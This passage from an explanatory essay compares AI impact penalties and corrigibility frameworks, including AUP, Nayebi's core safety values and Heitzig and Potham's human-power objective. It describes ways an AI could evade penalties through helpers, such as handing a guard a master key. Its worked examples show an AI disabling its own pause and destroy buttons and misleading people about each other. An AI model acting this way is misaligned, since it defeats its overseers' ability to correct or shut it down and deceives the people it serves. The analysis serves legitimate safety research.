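Side effects are the clearest case, because an agent in SafeLife can destroy every green cell without becoming any better or worse at its task. Krakovna expected a penalty based on the agent's own reward to do badly there. Turner's team tried the primary reward as the auxiliary goal in SafeLife, using the older formula. The agent earned about as much reward as PPO, which has no penalty, and caused about as many side effects. Changes in its attainable reward did not correlate with the damage.

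Turner had already accepted that the new version would perform poorly in SafeLife, and replied that it was meant for a different problem. SafeLife contains nobody for the agent to gain power over. Turner argued that a superintelligent AI that people still controlled would learn that breaking vases got it into trouble, so what mattered was keeping it from escaping their control.

Krakovna was not convinced that power was the main danger. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world. In her example, an AI designing new viruses accidentally lets one escape from the laboratory. The AI isn't penalized for the pandemic, because the pandemic doesn't make it better at designing viruses, but it is penalized for reading biology textbooks, which do. Likewise, if the AI hired a careless technician who let the virus out, the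 penalty would count the technician's skill but not the accident.

She also suspected that an agent whose reward and penalty directly oppose each other would either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ. The off-switch level couldn't rule this out. Krakovna proposed a test in which the AI could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while also taking over the world, or do nothing. The new version would have to produce the first outcome, not just switch between the other two as λ changed. No one seems to have run such a test.

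Shah restated the objection in terms of two agents. A person is worse off when they become less able to pursue their own goal, but the penalty restrains the AI's ability to pursue a different goal. The penalty would still protect people if limiting the AI's progress on its own goal kept its power low, and if low power left everybody else free to act. Shah doubted that the penalty would keep the AI's power low unless it was so strong that the AI did nothing.

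### Paperclips, repairs and propaganda

Turner summed up the idea as optimising a goal without becoming more able to optimise it. Shah didn't know what this could mean. Optimising something over time means doing things now that allow more of it later, which seems to be the same as becoming more able to optimise it. An AI that avoided this could take only actions that further the goal immediately, and would be too short-sighted to be useful.

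Turner replied with the example of a factory manager. The owner wants plenty of paperclips this month, but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems, as long as the factory's capacity stays at its starting level. Turner then distinguished three plans. The first makes ten paperclips a day. The second also makes ten a day, but takes over the planet and controls a conglomerate that could make millions. The third takes over the planet and makes millions. The owner would accept only the first, even though the second makes the same number of paperclips.

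Shah thought this made sense only because the owner had named the forbidden actions, and even then the limits were unclear. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy another factory, force the workers to stay longer, switch to steel that causes fewer defects, or use propaganda to get other people to hand over their paperclips. Shah also asked what it would mean to optimise for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it.

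The equation does count the propaganda case, which is influence over people. If propaganda would bring in more paperclips than the manager could otherwise get, it raises attainable primary reward. But the equation doesn't distinguish propaganda from ordinary maintenance. Repairing a machine incurs a penalty of λ/γ when it is the best available move and yields no immediate reward, and so does launching the propaganda when that is the best move. The owner in Turner's example would surely want to treat the two differently.

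A uniform penalty also undermines the plan of lowering λ gradually. The best move towards a catastrophe and the best move in a harmless plan both incur a penalty of λ/γ, so the plans' total penalties could differ tenfold only if the harmless plan made much slower progress or took far fewer steps. Shah's calculation implied that the penalties for following the best policy indefinitely would always outweigh the rewards, but it added up the penalties without discounting them. If they are discounted like the rewards, they total λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or 11.1λ at γ = 0.9, which a sufficiently rewarding task could outweigh.

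Shah then tried a constant denominator of 1. In a predictable world where idling leaves everything exactly as it was, the penalties for moves at least as good as idling add up to a running cost for being in each state, equal to k · V_R(s) with k = λ(1 − γ)/γ. The AI then pays for being in good positions, in proportion to how good they are. Shah compared both versions to satisficing, which means settling for a good enough result, and to quantilization, which means choosing at random among the better options. Either of those would be simpler. (The calculation leaves out independent helpers altogether, since with one at work the world changes while the AI idles.)

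Turner called Shah's questions good but put off answering them. That left open whether repairs, longer hours, better steel and propaganda count as gaining ability, and what the rule would mean for a task like curing cancer. Turner still believed there was a natural distinction, even if the equation didn't capture it.

Another commenter later pointed out a simpler problem. Suppose an AI earns reward only for finished paperclips, and on this step it can only move its arm towards the wire. Moving the arm then brings no reward and incurs a penalty. Turner agreed that it was strange to penalize an agent for approaching its objective. In 2020 Turner had been 65% confident that, for a superhuman AI, penalizing gains in its ability to achieve its own goal was better than penalizing gains for other goals. About a year later Turner thought it was worse, and that penalizing average gains across many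 goals led to more sensible incentives. That change would bring back the auxiliary goals, and with them the problem of helpers that don't affect the AI's ability to achieve those goals.

By then Turner also had doubts that no choice of goal would settle. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Turner reported being less excited about using impact penalties on advanced AI, partly because of competition. If designers could set how much impact to allow, many firms would each choose their own limit, and Turner expected somebody to set it too high. Turner and colleagues had similarly warned in the SafeLife paper that developers might cut corners if the penalty made their agents perform worse. Developers would have a strong reason to do so if their AI incurred a penalty for every useful step.

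## Adding other agents to the penalty

A penalty that uses the AI's own goal still measures what one particular agent could achieve. Armstrong calls such penalties indexical. A designer could change which agents the penalty covers, rather than the goal, by giving the AI's helpers a penalty of their own or by adding other agents' abilities and interests to the formula.

### Helpers that inherit the AI's values

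*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, places constraints on an AI's helpers. In each round of a repeated game, the AI can propose an action and wait for a person's approval, act without asking, or switch itself off. Its reward is a weighted sum of five terms, which cover waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can't make up for acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact.

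The impact term adapts AUP to an AI that can't see the whole state of the world and has to rely on its beliefs:

PENALTY = (1/k) · Σ over i of | E_b∅[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)] |

The auxiliary functions u_1 to u_k assign each state S a number between 0 and 1. The AI has beliefs b′ about the state after it has acted and heard the person's reply. The beliefs b∅ are those it would expect to have if it did nothing on this step while people carried on without it. This is the stepwise baseline again, so the effect of a helper already at work still cancels out.

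If u is the chance that the guard opens door D when asked, correcting his pay record incurs a penalty of 0.5. But the AI can also incur a penalty just for learning something, because b′ includes the person's reply and b∅ doesn't. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the guard is friendly and would open D six times in ten, and a 50% chance that he is unfriendly and would never open it. If his reply shows that he is friendly, the AI's estimate of u rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and it incurs a penalty of 0.3 even though it hasn't changed him.

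One of Nayebi's auxiliary functions measures what others could do about the off-switch:

u(S) = max over π_env of Pr(the AI goes off within one step, if it does nothing)

The maximum is taken over everything that people and the rest of the environment might do. If the AI sends the only operator to another building, u falls from 1 to 0, but if it persuades the operator never to use the switch, u stays at 1 because the operator could still press it. The reassuring report that cut the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 would not affect this term, although ordinary AUP gave the report a penalty of 3.6. Nayebi describes the term as covering any change in the probability of a press, but that would require an estimate of what the operator is likely to do, not a maximum.

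The AI can also start new agents by supplying their source code, weights or a prompt. Each new agent must shut down on request, leave the off-switch alone and hold its own helpers to the same rules. Nayebi ensures this by defining the action that starts a new agent so that it copies all five terms into that agent.

In the corridor world, the second robot would then have its own impact term, based on its own abilities, and would be penalized for approaching the red button just as the first robot would. It might never set off, since every step changes its distance from the red button and avoiding impact takes priority over the task. Nayebi suggests ignoring impacts below some threshold. However, with a threshold of 0.05 and D as the only auxiliary goal, the AI could raise the guard's compliance from 0.3 to 0.8 in ten unpenalized steps.

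Inheritance also leaves each agent with a separate penalty. Suppose a door has two locks that two people must open at the same moment, and the AI gives one key to each of two subagents. The subagents could open the door together whenever their task required it, but neither could open it alone. If each expects the other to stick to its present task, neither one's measured ability changes.

### What the theorem guarantees

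Nayebi's Theorem 3 bounds the chance that, at some point in T rounds, the AI acts without approval, switches itself off unasked, lies or has an avoidable impact:

Pr(failure) ≤ ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Here ε combines the gap between the AI's learned reward and the intended reward with the gap between its plan and the best plan. C grows as the safety margins between the weights shrink. The bound is zero when both gaps are zero.

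The theorem assumes that the learned reward is nearly right in every possible history, including situations the AI has never met. The margins must also exceed anything the AI could gain or lose across all later rounds. The extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* states that, even in the most favourable case, a designer can achieve this by raising the weights only if γ is below 1/3. It recommends clipping the rewards otherwise.

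Even 1/3 seems too high a limit for γ. The margin for the impact term is at most its weight, α₄. The three weights above it are larger, so the amount at stake later is more than 2 · 4α₄ · γ/(1 − γ). The margin can exceed this only if γ is below 1/9. At γ = 0.1, the sum in the bound for ten rounds is about 1.1 billion, so ε · C must be below one in a billion for the bound to rule anything out.

A second part of the theorem concerns gradual loss of control, which a meter tracks from 0 to 1. If none of the other failures occurs, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of the meter passing one half within ten rounds is at most exp(−0.5²/20), or about 99%.

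The theorem assumes inheritance, so Nayebi separately considers attackers who overwrite an agent's values. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds an agent that idles while the program runs and breaks a rule if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether such agents were safe could also determine whether any program would finish, which no algorithm can do.

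A designer may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. A verifier can also simulate an agent for a limited number of steps, but the test in Nayebi's proof accepts any agent whose estimated chance of a violation is below a quarter.

A person whom the AI recruits, such as the guard, doesn't inherit its impact term or its duty to leave the off-switch alone, because the AI doesn't supply his source code, weights or prompt. The same is true of an AI agent that already works for another company. The framework protects against such helpers mainly through its approval step, which requires a person to agree before the AI releases the master key. This may well be a better safeguard than the penalty, as long as the person who approves isn't the guard and can foresee what the guard will do with the key.

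### Penalizing what any agent could achieve

To cover the guard too, the formula could drop its reference to the AI. Let V_R^j(s) be the most that agent j could achieve for goal R from state s. One simple version would be

PENALTY = Σ over j and R of | V_R^j(actual state) − V_R^j(baseline state) |

where j runs over every agent in the world.

This version counts abilities that the guard never uses. Suppose the building has 50 doors, each with its own auxiliary goal, and he can open only D until the AI gives him the master key. With the key he could open any door on the next step, so 49 of his own values rise from 0 to 0.9, adding 44.1 to the penalty. Ordinary AUP would count only the 0.9 for door E, which he is going to open.

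The penalty depends on how the formula combines the agents. If it used only the most capable agent for each goal, and a locksmith could already open every door, giving the guard the key would add nothing to the penalty. The auxiliary rewards also mustn't refer to the AI. As a commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* pointed out, a reward for the AI pressing a button doesn't count a helper pressing it.

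Computing the sum also requires a list of agents and of what each could do. When the commenter proposed auxiliary rewards that any helper would trigger, Armstrong objected that this would require a general way to identify subagents, and he suspected that none exists. The commenter replied that the designer would only have to recognise the state before the helper existed. That reply works for a penalty on what happens in the world, but a sum over agents' abilities still requires the list. Existing tests for agency can count a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent.

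Even with a perfect list, the penalty wouldn't distinguish an accomplice from a student. Giving the guard the master key would incur the same penalty if the guard wanted it for fire drills, and teaching somebody a trade would incur a large penalty too.

The AI may also gain a reason to stop people from becoming more capable. Suppose the guard spends his corrected pay on a locksmith's course and learns to open ten more doors. Under an inaction baseline, he would never have taken the course, so the AI incurs a penalty of 9 on every later step, which it could avoid by making sure he fails. A stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also lets a helper grow more powerful without penalizing the AI. Turner described much the same dilemma in 2018, but for people's actions rather than their abilities.

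### Giving weight to other agents' interests

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' prospects to the AI's reward. The AI earns its ordinary reward r₁ while it works. On the step that takes it to a final state s′, it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ over V of P(V) · V(s′)

Each V gives the future reward that some other agent could expect from s′, and P(V) is the probability the AI assigns to that V. The AI doesn't need to know who the other agents are. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the AI gives to its own reward and to theirs. In this formula, unlike in AUP, the other agents pursue their own goals and may do so imperfectly.

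One variant replaces the average with the worst case. Another replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the AI loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing for making them better off.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents, one arriving after the other, must each make a box in a locked factory that has only one key. When the first agent, the AI, gave no weight to the second agent, it left with the key. When it gave the second agent some weight, it returned the key. With more weight, it also brought the second agent extra wood, which lowered its own reward by 12.

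In another experiment both agents worked at once. The AI added a share of the other agent's reward at every step, and the second agent followed a fixed routine. With α₁ at 1, the results were:

| Weight on the second agent | AI's reward | Second agent's reward | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
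| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent go first |

The first threshold is so low because returning the key costs the AI 1 and saves the other agent 90.

Under this rule, a guard who serves the AI's goal counts as a benefit. Suppose he also wants door E open. With both weights at 1, giving him the key is worth 0.9 to the AI for its task and another 0.9 for his satisfaction, so the rule gives the AI more reason to recruit him. The variant that ignores gains removes the second 0.9 but adds no penalty.

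The rule does count what the guard does to others. When the AI had him report a colleague who then lost her job, AUP usually counted nothing. Under this rule, her loss reduces the AI's reward if the designer has included her and the AI can predict it.

The designer has to estimate what people want and how they behave, and put their rewards on a common scale. An AI that expects a large loss at the end may also avoid finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is sure to reach an end.

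The weights can also lead the AI to restrict one person for another's sake. In one example, a shortcut runs through the garden of an agent who gets very upset when anybody walks through it. When the AI gave this agent ten times the weight of the others, it built a fence, which lowered its own reward by 50 and forced a third agent to take the long way round.

This can happen even when nobody intends it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that help one user while a bystander is present. Between 27% and 96% of its randomly generated gridworlds contained cases where the bystander lost control, depending heavily on the assistant's objective and capability.

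### Human power as the objective

Heitzig and Potham go further and give the AI no task of its own. It tries to increase people's power, which they measure by

X_h = Σ over g of V_h(g)²

where V_h(g) is the chance that person h would reach goal g, given how everyone is likely to behave. Someone who can choose freely among n outcomes has X = n. Squaring the chances makes two certain options worth more than four uncertain ones. At each moment the AI's reward is

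U = −(Σ over h of 1/X_h)^η

The reciprocals give most weight to the people with the least power, and an η above 1 discourages swings in power over time.

Suppose that the guard can open either of two doors without the master key and any of 50 with it, that each door is a possible goal, and that a colleague has two options of her own. With η set to 1 for simplicity, the rewards are:

| What happens | Guard's X | Colleague's X | U |
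|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| The guard gets the master key | 50 | 2 | −0.52 |
| He gets the key and leaves her with one option | 50 | 1 | −1.02 |
| He gets the key but obeys the AI four times in five | 2.96 | 2 | −0.84 |

The second row is the same whether or not he uses the key to serve the AI, so a stronger helper counts as a benefit here too.

The guard's obedience reduces the benefit. If the AI always tells him to open E, he is certain to reach that goal but reaches each of the other 49 only one time in five, so X = 1 + 49 × 0.04 = 2.96. This measure therefore counts his obedience as a loss for him, whereas AUP would count it as a gain for the AI. An obedient guard with the key still scores better than a free guard without it. If the AI instead made him want to open E, X would stay at 50, because the measure covers all his possible goals, whichever one he has.

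The third row shows how the formula protects people with little power. However many doors the guard could open, his gain wouldn't make up for the colleague losing his last choice. But gains to two people could outweigh one person's loss. If three people start with two options each, U is −1.5. If one of them drops to a single option while the other two rise to 50 each, U rises to −1.04.

In their 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham raise each reciprocal to a power ξ and prove that the last choice is safe against gains to k other people if ξ is at least log₂(k + 1). For a thousand other people, this threshold is about 10. The paper also requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged. An AI could therefore make one helper enormously powerful without a loss, unless its model predicted that the helper would obstruct other people.

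Several of Heitzig and Potham's worked examples show what such an AI would do with its own power. In one, the AI opens a series of boxes full of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. It hands over the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more switches than the person it is helping. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too.

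In another example, the AI can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually disables only the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. But it also disables the pause button when a person has about 100 options with its help and only one without, and has a 1% chance of pressing each available button at every step. The more people depend on the AI, the harder it becomes to switch off. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it might one day start acting at random or trying to reduce people's power.

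The AI may also mislead people about each other. In one game, two people can each yield or insist. If one yields and the other insists, the one who yields has a 1/3 chance of reaching their goal, the one who insists is certain to reach theirs, and neither would do better by switching. If both yield, each has a 3/4 chance. The AI gets both to yield by making each believe that the other will insist. When the chances are squared and ξ and η are both 1, this raises U from −10 to −3.6.

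The only experiment in the 2025 paper uses a gridworld with one robot and one person, who is behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The gridworld contained nobody else who could lose power as a result.

A designer who wants the AI to do an ordinary task could use human power as a constraint instead. The 2026 paper mentions a rule that total human power must never fall below its starting level, though this rule might be impossible to satisfy. Giving the guard the master key would satisfy it easily, and his added power would let the AI take some power from other people without breaking the rule.
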